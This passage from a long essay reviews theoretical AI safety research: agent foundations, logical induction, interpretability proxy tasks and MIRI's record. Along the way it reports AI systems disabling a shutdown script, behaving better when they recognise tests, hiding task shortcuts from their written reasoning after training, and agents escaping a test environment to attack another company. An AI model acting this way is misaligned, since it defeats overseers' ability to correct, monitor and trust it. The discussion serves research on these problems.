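Millidge also describes what happens to a whole field when evidence is scarce. Many hypotheses are about equally likely, and researchers drift among them. Schools form around the people who made the first arguments, and their followers fill in details and build increasingly elaborate cases against rival schools. The participants probably find this exciting, and it becomes clear only later that little has changed. Millidge sees this pattern in astronomy before the telescope and, more tentatively, in particle physics today, where new experimental evidence is extremely hard to get. Particle physicists are very good at mathematics, so mathematical talent doesn't seem to protect a field much from this pattern.

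The historical evidence is more mixed than Millidge's conclusion suggests. Steam engines ran for more than 150 years before physicists fully understood them. But Millidge adds that a delay of even 50 years between the first superintelligent systems and a theory of them would probably be fatal, which is a reason to want the theory sooner than history suggests it would come. Theory has also sometimes guided technology. Maxwell's equations came decades before radio, and physicists knew most of the relevant theory before they built nuclear weapons. Maxwell, though, had many years of other people's experiments to work from.

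Millidge's example of evolution seems to count against the argument. Natural selection follows from facts that people had always been able to observe: children inherit characteristics from their parents, some parents have more children than others, and the difference depends partly on those characteristics. Nobody put these facts together until Darwin and Wallace. Millidge takes this as a sign of how weak unaided reasoning is. But people already had the evidence and lacked the idea, so it is not obvious that more experiments would have helped.

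Millidge still wants researchers to work on theory, which is needed to apply lessons from small models to larger ones. The proposal is to deliberately create deception and other bad behaviour in models too weak to be dangerous, learn to measure it, and build the theory from the results. If those lessons don't carry over to powerful systems, Millidge would try to contain such a system long enough to learn why. If containment fails too, Millidge shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, and the only remaining hope is a general theory that has to work the first time.

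### Valid proofs about the wrong system

The calculation with 20 steps doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error that a test can catch. One is invalid reasoning, in which a conclusion doesn't follow from its assumptions. The other is irrelevance, in which the conclusion follows but the assumptions don't describe the system people care about.

Mathematicians can use a proof assistant to check in seconds or minutes whether every step of a proof is valid, and the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation. Few experimental scientists get feedback this quick and impartial. The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that mathematicians have no outside tests.

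A proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem is relevant to a real system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theorem about AI agents relies on five modelling assumptions, such as that the agent has a fixed utility function, and that each independently has an 80% chance of being true of the real system. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so even a flawless proof has only that chance of applying to the real system. The table combines these figures with the earlier ones for a 20-step proof to show the chance that the proof is both valid and relevant.

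| | Nobody tests the assumptions | A test finds and corrects 80% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the proof | 12% | 29% |
| A proof assistant checks the proof | 33% | 82% |

Checking the proof nearly triples the chance of success in either column, but the chance can't rise above 33% unless the assumptions are tested. Correcting an assumption usually means proving a new theorem, though proving one now takes much less work than it used to.

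The 33% is too low for some theorems. A theorem can be useful even if an assumption is slightly false, as long as it bounds the resulting error. Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents and causal models does this, since an agent that is only nearly optimal still determines an approximate model. Other theorems give no guarantee for a system that violates their assumptions even slightly, so there is more reason to worry about their relevance.

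The commenter who attacked Altair's defence of agent foundations was mainly worried about irrelevance. In the commenter's view, mathematics tempts people who are good at it because it seems to offer certainty, but that certainty is unjustified until somebody knows that the model is useful for the problem. Meanwhile, a researcher can keep proving true lemmas indefinitely. The commenter added that the main ideas of agent foundations predate the dominance of deep learning, so nobody could have fitted them to the systems that now exist.

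Another commenter objected that many basic scientific concepts came from thought alone, such as Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The commenter granted that people forget failed theories, but said that they forget most experiments too, and that a few great successes may justify all the failures. The critic answered that scientists had tested those theories thoroughly, repairing some and discarding others, and that agent foundations lacks this process. Schrödinger's prediction supports both positions, because it came from reasoning but biologists could check it by examining DNA.

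Altair thought the critic had exaggerated. Altair had used "experiments" to mean running neural network code, not every way of checking ideas against reality. Altair worried constantly about whether assumptions matched reality, and intended to look for concrete applications once there was a theory that made strong claims. After more than three years, there was still no such theory, and Altair would not have been surprised if it took a few more.

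Worrying about assumptions is a good habit, but it relies on the author's own judgement, which is unreliable according to the second premise. The critic's example is John Wentworth's work. Wentworth once wrote that theory running ahead of schedule while practice falls behind may be a sign that the theory has lost touch with reality, but he concluded that the gap was still too small to worry about. According to the critic, he later tried to turn the theory into a practical product and failed. One failed product is weak evidence against a theory, but Wentworth could not have got that evidence from another theorem, and it came about two years after he first noted the possible problem.

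Altair and the critic agree that a theory must eventually be tested against reality, but they disagree about how long researchers can safely put off the test. That depends on how much a researcher builds on the theory in the meantime. Someone who spends three years comparing possible definitions without committing to one loses less if a definition turns out to be bad than someone who spends those years proving theorems about it.

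### Fast feedback on the wrong measure

Researchers who work on real networks can deceive themselves too, even when they get new measurements every day. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains why the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had found that it is "easy to fool ourselves when doing research".

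Its main example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features, in the hope that people can label each feature. The team spent much of 2024 on this method and measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations for a given number of active features. It found designs that improved this score. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for understanding a model, or how small the error had to be.

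The team learned far more when it applied the features to tasks. If the features captured real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should have generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. The features were also disappointing for making a model forget particular knowledge, though they were good for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. The team then moved most of its effort elsewhere, and it doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence from the original score.

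The fourth premise doesn't apply to this example. The work was about trained networks, including very large ones, and the feedback was fast, numerical and independent of anyone's opinion. The feedback still misled the team for months, because the number didn't measure what the team wanted to know. So even fast feedback and a connection to real networks aren't enough to prevent self-deception.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes proxy tasks as the remedy. These are objective tasks on today's models that show whether research is moving towards a more distant goal. To choose one, researchers ask whether success would change their minds about how close they are to the distant goal. Reducing the autoencoder's error would not, but identifying a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model would. When the aim is to understand something, the task can be to make and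 test a falsifiable prediction. The team aims to get a good indication within two weeks of whether an approach is working. It advises people who follow their curiosity to set a time limit in advance, and to extend it no more than once if they still have no proxy task.

The team also advises people to try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems on a computer that would shut it down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time. Someone who had started from a theory of why agents resist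 shutdown could have spent a long time explaining the original behaviour.

Mathematical theories can pass the proxy-task test. The team writes that it would be delighted if singular learning theory produced a method that verifiably worked on an important task. The prediction that a transformer would contain a particular fractal was also a good test of understanding, because the fractal could easily have been absent. But the team does not think toy models, or even models the size of GPT-2 small, are generally reliable places to look for insights, since their quirks may not carry over to the largest systems. It asks for a stronger justification before starting a project on such small models. Most of the successful predictions from computational mechanics are about models like these.

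A commenter on the post objected that this way of choosing projects would have ruled out the greatest discoveries, since Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. The team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and thinks some researchers should pursue it. But its advice is about the balance of the field, and it expects there to be too much basic science already because researchers enjoy it. That may be true of interpretability, but agent foundations is a small field, so this is a weaker reason to discourage work on it.

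### When experiments mislead

Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. When people work hard to improve a measure, it tends to stop reflecting what it was supposed to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes openly that it is about to lie. This detector could get a perfect score on a test set full of such admissions and still miss all the important cases, in which the model deceives without announcing it.

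Similarly, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the result was less reassuring because the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction in its internal activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Even that figure may be too low, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests.

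Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which training made a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. A penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks was accidentally applied to that reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while seeing less of what the model was doing. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes while it reasons.

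These cases weaken the third premise, which assumes that tests remove errors. A test can also add an error and make people more confident in it. In the calculation with 20 steps, a test that wrongly approves most bad steps leaves the chance of success near 36%, but the author now believes it is 82%. This danger is greatest in AI safety, because few other scientists study an object that can recognise the experiment and change its behaviour in response. The danger also adds to the failures that Wentworth says trial and error will miss.

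Even so, measurement exposed the mistake in both cases. Anthropic's researchers intervened inside the model, and Google could count the shortcuts that the model did not mention. A theorist whose definition of deception is wrong has no equivalent second measurement. But the cases do show that researchers need ideas about what a test might be missing, and such ideas often come from theory. People had discussed the possibility that a system would behave well only during tests long before any model did so.

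### Testing ideas without a network

In a 2025 essay on using AI to automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered which kinds of research are easy to evaluate. He considers conceptual research the hardest to evaluate, because neither experiments nor formal methods help much. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could evaluate it with predictions and mathematics. Carlsmith thus treats formal methods, like experiments, as one of the main things that make research easier to evaluate, which contradicts the idea that mathematicians work without feedback.

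Carlsmith is right about theorems, but most mathematical work on AI safety comes with the further claim that the theorem will matter for some future system. Einstein's theory had mathematics to show what followed from it and observations to show that it described the world. A theorem about an ideal agent has the mathematics but not the observations, so the claim that it matters is often conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, which people evaluate by arguing.

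One reply to Carlsmith argues that this harms whole fields as well as individuals. Some people with good judgement can work out the truth from scattered hints, but they can't persuade everyone else with hints alone. In the sciences, they can collect direct evidence until resistance becomes absurd. Philosophers can't do this, so bad philosophical ideas survive, and the people who hold them rise to positions where they hire others like themselves. Proof can settle disputes about what follows from a definition, as direct evidence does in the sciences, but it can't settle whether the definition is a good one.

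In another reply, a commenter defends conceptual thinking with an example from neuroscience. They wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers after releasing them, and found published figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The commenter's explanation was that one figure measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, which can happen well before any cell reabsorbs it. Someone had to think of the hidden assumption that both figures measured reabsorption, because the data from either experiment would not have revealed it.

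Carlsmith answered that once someone has proposed such an explanation, others can test it. The commenter disagreed, arguing that people can usually check a reviewer's claim that a model lacks some important concept, but not a claim that nothing is missing. Similarly, one bad outcome that a formal specification permits is enough to show that it is incomplete, but failing to think of one is weak evidence that it is complete.

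Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. The usual methods of science and engineering still help, but they no longer come with guarantees. Shimi therefore looks for other methods in theoretical computer science, where researchers learn a great deal without experiments.

One of these methods is reduction, in which a proof that an easy problem is impossible shows that every harder problem is impossible too. Someone who can't run 5 kilometres, for example, can't run a marathon. Shimi applies this to Goodhart's law, which sceptics say assumes a fixed true goal, whereas human values keep changing. Shimi replies that a fixed target should be easier to hit than a moving one, so if the fixed one is hard to hit, the objection doesn't make the problem easier. Shimi admits that people dispute whether the moving target is harder, but with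 the reduction they at least know what to argue about.

Barrier theorems help researchers abandon hopeless attempts early. Complexity theorists have proved that three families of techniques cannot settle P versus NP by themselves. Anyone with an idea for a proof can check whether it goes beyond these techniques before working on it for years. Shimi thinks that Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, plays a similar role in alignment. It quickly rules out arguments that a system will have good values merely because it is clever. But the thesis is a philosophical claim, not a theorem, so it is a less secure barrier.

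Shimi's most detailed example is the simplex method, which Reluplex extends. Mathematicians had proved that it takes exponentially long on some inputs, yet it was fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference by adding a little random noise to each input and averaging the running time. The slow inputs turned out to be so rare and isolated that almost any small change to one produces an input the method handles quickly. Shimi sees a similar pattern in theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues about agents in certain environments. For every goal, most rearranged versions of it give the agent a reason to pursue subgoals such as gaining resources or preserving itself, and the exceptions are rare, like the slow inputs. Neither Turner nor Bostrom, who made an earlier informal version of the argument, claims to know which goals people will give to AI.

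Reductions, barriers and counterexamples expose invalid reasoning and overly broad claims, often within an afternoon. But the simplex example also supports the critics. Spielman and Teng had a puzzle to solve because people had run the simplex method on practical problems and found that it was fast. Without that experience, theorists would have had a valid proof that the method could be slow and no reason to suspect that the worst case was the wrong thing to study. The random-label experiment gave them a similar reason to doubt that capacity was the right thing to study.

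A theorist with no network to test can still use the proxy-task method by stating in advance what would count as failure. They could set a numerical target, as the Alignment Research Center has since done, or name a property that a trained network should have if the theory fits. The self-deception argument is strongest against researchers who can't describe any observation that would make them drop their definitions, and much weaker against those who have specified a test, even if they can't run it yet.

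### Judging research before anyone has tested it

When tests are unavailable, somebody still has to judge which research is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models do this for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals. For each question, four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

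Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion did not improve this overall, as agreement between people from different pairs was 49% across all the revised judgements. It reached 68% only for the judgements, fewer than a fifth of the total, in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and they used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that experienced researchers would choose the expected answer 77% of the time. AI models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and every other model was within the range that guessing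 would produce.

Even the 60% may be luck, because a model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and the test included 19 models. A better sign is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But when Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance.

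A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. More time would probably have removed some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Careful reading would not settle either of these, though an experiment could settle many of the disagreements about facts.

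The study measured agreement with ten researchers, who could all make the same mistake, and did not test whether the proposals would have worked. Another benchmark, *TastyBench*, instead uses an outcome, how quickly a paper gathers citations. This avoids relying on a panel, but citations also depend on what is fashionable, so a paper with a popular error would score well.

*TASTE* is only indirect evidence for the second premise, because its judges had not written the proposals and none of the proposals was for mathematical work. Still, if researchers with nothing at stake barely agree about experiments in their own field, an author is unlikely to judge a theory well after years of work on it. The result should also make critics more cautious, because someone who reads an agent foundations paper and declares it irrelevant is making the same kind of untested judgement and has no better track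 record.

The AI models' poor scores matter because the same models have made proofs much faster to produce. A theorist can now get many more lemmas from them than before, but little help in deciding which lemmas are about anything real. If the assumptions are wrong, faster proofs will mainly let a theorist build more on them before anyone notices.

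## The record of mathematical work on idealised agents

Agent foundations has the longest record of any mathematics for AI safety that began without a connection to neural networks. MIRI made this its main work in 2013, so there is now more than a decade of results to judge. Its open problems, which were stated without reference to weights or training, concerned how an ideal reasoner should learn about a world that contains it, make decisions that others can predict, estimate mathematical facts it has no time to work out, and trust a successor more capable than itself.

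### Why MIRI started with idealised problems

MIRI explained its choice in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of orbits. Alfonso, a sceptic, assumes that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a spaceplane at it and steering. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute, replies that nobody knows how to plot any path from the Earth to the Moon. Her colleagues are studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever.

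In the real world, this problem has a short answer. On a perfectly round Earth with no air, a cannonball fired horizontally keeps circling if gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away. This requires v²/R = g, where v is the cannonball's speed, R the Earth's radius and g the acceleration due to gravity, so v = √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. A rocket in low orbit travels at nearly this speed.

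Alfonso objects that real spaceplanes will not be fired from cannons. Beth answers that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She also wants exact problems because one researcher can show another that a precise design fails, whereas someone with an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders can always insist that their rocket will be fine. MIRI thus valued idealised mathematics partly as a source of feedback and did not expect certainty from it. Beth says she aims to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%.

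The analogy is persuasive because the cannonball and the rocket obey the same law of gravity. Nobody knows whether an ideal reasoner and a trained network share such a law. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* points out that, besides theory, rocket engineers needed fuel, materials that could survive extreme heat, and ways to communicate with the rocket, and that many of these problems were at least as hard as the theory.

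Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave a more practical reason in 2017. He expected some early choices in AI design to make systems extremely hard to align, and hoped basic theory would help designers avoid them. He compared these to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still causing security flaws decades later. The comparison fits AI that people design piece by piece better than it fits neural networks, whose internal methods nobody chooses.

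### Logical induction

One of Beth's side projects stands in for logical uncertainty, a real problem that MIRI worked on. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas a sensible person who hasn't computed the digit would say 10%.

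*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such judgements that treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a list of prices Pₙ, and a slow process of deduction produces a growing set Dₙ of proved statements. Traders are programs that buy and sell at the published prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

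A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit. The possibilities are all the ways of assigning truth and falsehood to statements that respect basic logic and agree with everything proved so far. The logical induction criterion is then a single sentence: no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices P₁, P₂, … relative to the deductions D₁, D₂, …

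For example, the criterion rules out persistently overpricing claims about the digits of π. Suppose the reasoner regularly prices the claim that some digit is a 7, and each digit is too far along for any efficient trader to compute in time. A tenth of these digits are 7s, but the reasoner keeps charging 30 cents. A trader starting with $1 can sell half a share for every dollar it has, wait until deduction settles the claim, and repeat. Its wealth grows by 15% when the digit is not a 7 and falls by 35% when it is. After 100 digits, ten of them 7s, the trader has about $3,900. It can never lose more than its original dollar and its profits have no limit, so the reasoner violates the criterion.

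If the price stayed well below 10 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits. If such a program exists, a trader could use it to make money even at 10 cents, so the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion by choosing prices at which the traders' orders cancel out. In a simplified version, one trader orders 0.1 − p shares when the price is p, so it buys below 10 cents and sells above. A second orders 0.3 − p shares. Together they order 0.4 − 2p, which is zero at 20 cents. At that price, the second trader buys a tenth of a share from the first and loses an average of one cent per digit. Its budget is limited, so it eventually has to stop, and the price then moves to 10 cents.

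The full algorithm combines more and more traders each day into one "supertrader" and sets prices that leave the supertrader with nothing to gain. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader could too, so none of them can.

This construction also makes the algorithm far too slow to run. Its list must eventually include every efficient trader, and almost all of them are useless. If one trader were added each day in order of program length, a good trader whose program takes 200 bits could come after about 10⁶⁰ others. Meanwhile, the algorithm has to run every trader already on the list and search for prices that cancel their combined orders. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently, that it cannot choose which questions to spend computation on, and that its good properties appear only in the limit or after a very long time. They call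 their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Connecting the theory to neural networks would take more than a faster algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion, so a reasoner could publish absurd prices for any finite period and still qualify. No finite set of answers from a language model could therefore show whether the model meets the criterion. Testing the theory on a network would first require a version with deadlines.

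### The outside reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, reviewed MIRI's research to decide how much to give it. MIRI chose five recent results that it considered noteworthy, favouring work by its newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had requested. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four results that had been written up as papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of these papers from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked for confidentiality while Open Philanthropy was commissioning the outside reviews. As a result, only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme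 officer, reviewed it, after seeing a presentation.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to reducing risks from AI and how much progress MIRI had made, and outside academics helped it assess the progress. Most reviewers found the papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the papers together were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on how a proof assistant can reason about a system like itself, which a reviewer found technically impressive. It was also the closest to working software.

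MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, their low opinion is weak evidence. But Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that reviewers had to explain which questions a paper addressed, and Dewey later gave the quality of these explanations as a reason to take their opinion more seriously. Dewey found the explanations generally thoughtful and accurate, which would be surprising if the reviewers had simply misunderstood the work.

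The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement looks more important now than it did in 2016, because the most capable AI systems are neural networks.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It did not want to rely too heavily on its own assessment, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the research. Of its advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

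Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, published a personal explanation of these doubts in 2017. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But Dewey gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, or about 10% after allowing for what other research might achieve.

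One reason was that Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, for example, is a formula for an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours the simpler ones. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but it did not seem to apply to real systems. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that Bayesian probability was a better example of useful basic theory. Bayesian probability does guide machine learning, but people could try it on ordinary data from the start, which nobody can do with logical induction.

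Dewey also thought that good basic science of AI would have attracted more support from AI researchers. Dewey recognised that this argument is less secure, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory even though Dewey considered it a significant advance in philosophy.

Dewey's remaining reason was that he thought a rival approach was more promising. It would train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to follow from a series of steps that people endorse. If this worked, agent foundations would have little to add. But Dragan and Popa describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled. Training can therefore make the reasoning that people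 read more acceptable without improving the system's behaviour. This weakens the case for the rival approach without making agent foundations any more applicable.

Dewey concluded that funders should support enough of this research to find out whether it was more important than it looked, and that MIRI was already about the right size for that. In the same year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. It had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

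The new review left the question of relevance open. Open Philanthropy wrote that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is a reasonable basis for a grant, because a small chance of a very large benefit can justify the cost. It is weaker support for the claim that the mathematics will fit real systems, since an expert can admire a theorem without knowing whether it describes anything engineers will build.

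### MIRI's own verdicts

The research programme whose failure MIRI announced in 2020 was separate from agent foundations, though people sometimes cite the announcement as a verdict on that work. MIRI had shifted its main effort to this new, mostly unpublished programme in 2017, and it involved much more engineering. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares described it as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that could be aligned, without relying on machine learning that uses gradient descent. He wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

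Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. The missing connection to neural networks was not among the reasons, since the programme was meant as an alternative to them.

Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. MIRI named two theories as its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

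By 2024 MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in technical research of any kind. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some at MIRI expected, which made it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in late 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also said that MIRI had changed its priorities because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI.

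MIRI (2024) then announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. It praised their work but said AI had progressed so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted this kind of research would produce significant results soon enough. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separately funded group, but decided that parting was best.

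The stated reason in 2024 was therefore a shortage of time, not the missing connection to neural networks. But the two are related, because a theory that already described current systems would need less time to become useful. And if developers can reach AGI by improving the methods they already use, a theory meant for a different kind of AI may never be applied.

MIRI's experience also complicates the argument that mathematicians should start early because their work is slow. MIRI started early, but after 11 years its leaders decided that the work was still too slow. An early start helps only if it leaves enough time to finish the work, and nobody knew in 2013 how early a start that required.

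### Altair's defence and the search for a connection

The research continued after the team left MIRI, and Altair defended it in August 2025. Altair argues that agent foundations reverses the usual order of science. Scientists normally observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, they already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and have to work out which phenomena will follow. For example, they might ask what fraction of AI systems will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources. On this view, researchers need to better understand the information they already have, and more data will not help them do so.

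The theory of computation is again the model for this work. Once people had a definition of computation that applied to any machine, they could prove theorems without checking them against hardware. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory without inventing the transistor. Researchers also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

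But knowing the learning algorithm isn't enough to know what it will produce. Generalisation theorists knew every step of gradient descent, yet it took an experiment with random labels to show that they were studying the wrong quantity. The comparison with computation also assumes that agency has a similarly simple definition. The critic who accused the field of inviting self-deception thinks computation may be unusual, because many intuitive ideas have resisted every attempt to formalise them.

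Altair also argues that experiments on existing models would be no use, because these models do not display the phenomenon in question. Powerful agents would display it, but they would be too dangerous to build just to experiment on. The critic replied that humans and current AI models both behave like agents in some ways, and that a theory that applies to neither is unlikely to describe the first powerful AI. Altair's position has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. A system that gets around unexpected obstacles displays at least part of what a theory of agents should explain, even if, as Altair could answer, these agents are still far weaker than the ones the theory is for.

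In a later exchange, Altair said the aim was a theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This aim is better and more demanding than the original post suggests. A commenter asked to see such predictions and said the field's persistent failure to connect its ideal models to real systems was a reason to doubt their relevance.

Some recent results suggest ways to connect this work to current neural networks. Researchers could apply the 2025 theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel to a trained network, since this requires knowing only the agent's choices. Researchers have already tested computational mechanics on transformers, but it is a theory of prediction, not of agents.

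Researchers could run a similar experiment based on logical induction. They could collect a language model's probabilities for thousands of mathematical claims it cannot quickly check, and see whether a simple betting rule makes money from them. A steady profit would reveal a pattern the model had missed, though it would not prove that the model violates the logical induction criterion, which concerns only the long run. The experiment would show whether the idea of unexploitable beliefs is useful for describing a real network.

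### What the work has produced

Agent foundations has been productive in the sense of yielding true results. Philosophers and mathematicians have discussed how to assign probabilities to unproved statements since at least 1950. They had already drawn up long lists of properties a good method should have when Garrabrant and colleagues derived many of these properties from one criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a partial solution to the problem, and its proofs will remain valid however AI develops.

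Changes in what engineers do are much harder to find. Supporters' claims are mostly about ideas. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because it produced much good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Changing how researchers talk about agents may eventually affect how engineers build them, but the employee named no case in which it had.

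It is even harder to judge whether the work has lowered the risk of harm from AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with publicising and sharpening the problem of giving AI the right values, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001, and with inspiring other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work. These contributions may well have reduced the risk, but the early writing came more than a decade before MIRI made agent foundations its main focus, so little of any reduction came from the theorems. In 2024 Bourgon said that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little technical progress compared with what aligning smarter-than-human systems would probably require.

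## The Alignment Research Center's move to a measurable target

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also began with abstract theory, but in 2025 its researchers set themselves a target that anyone can check by running a program. This makes it possible to compare the same group's theoretical work before and after it had a test.

### From hidden knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC's early work was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it represents internally but doesn't reveal in its outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes a model that predicts a bank's camera footage to help prevent robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage of a quiet bank, even though something inside it represents the burglary. The visitor thought the problem made philosophical sense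 but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

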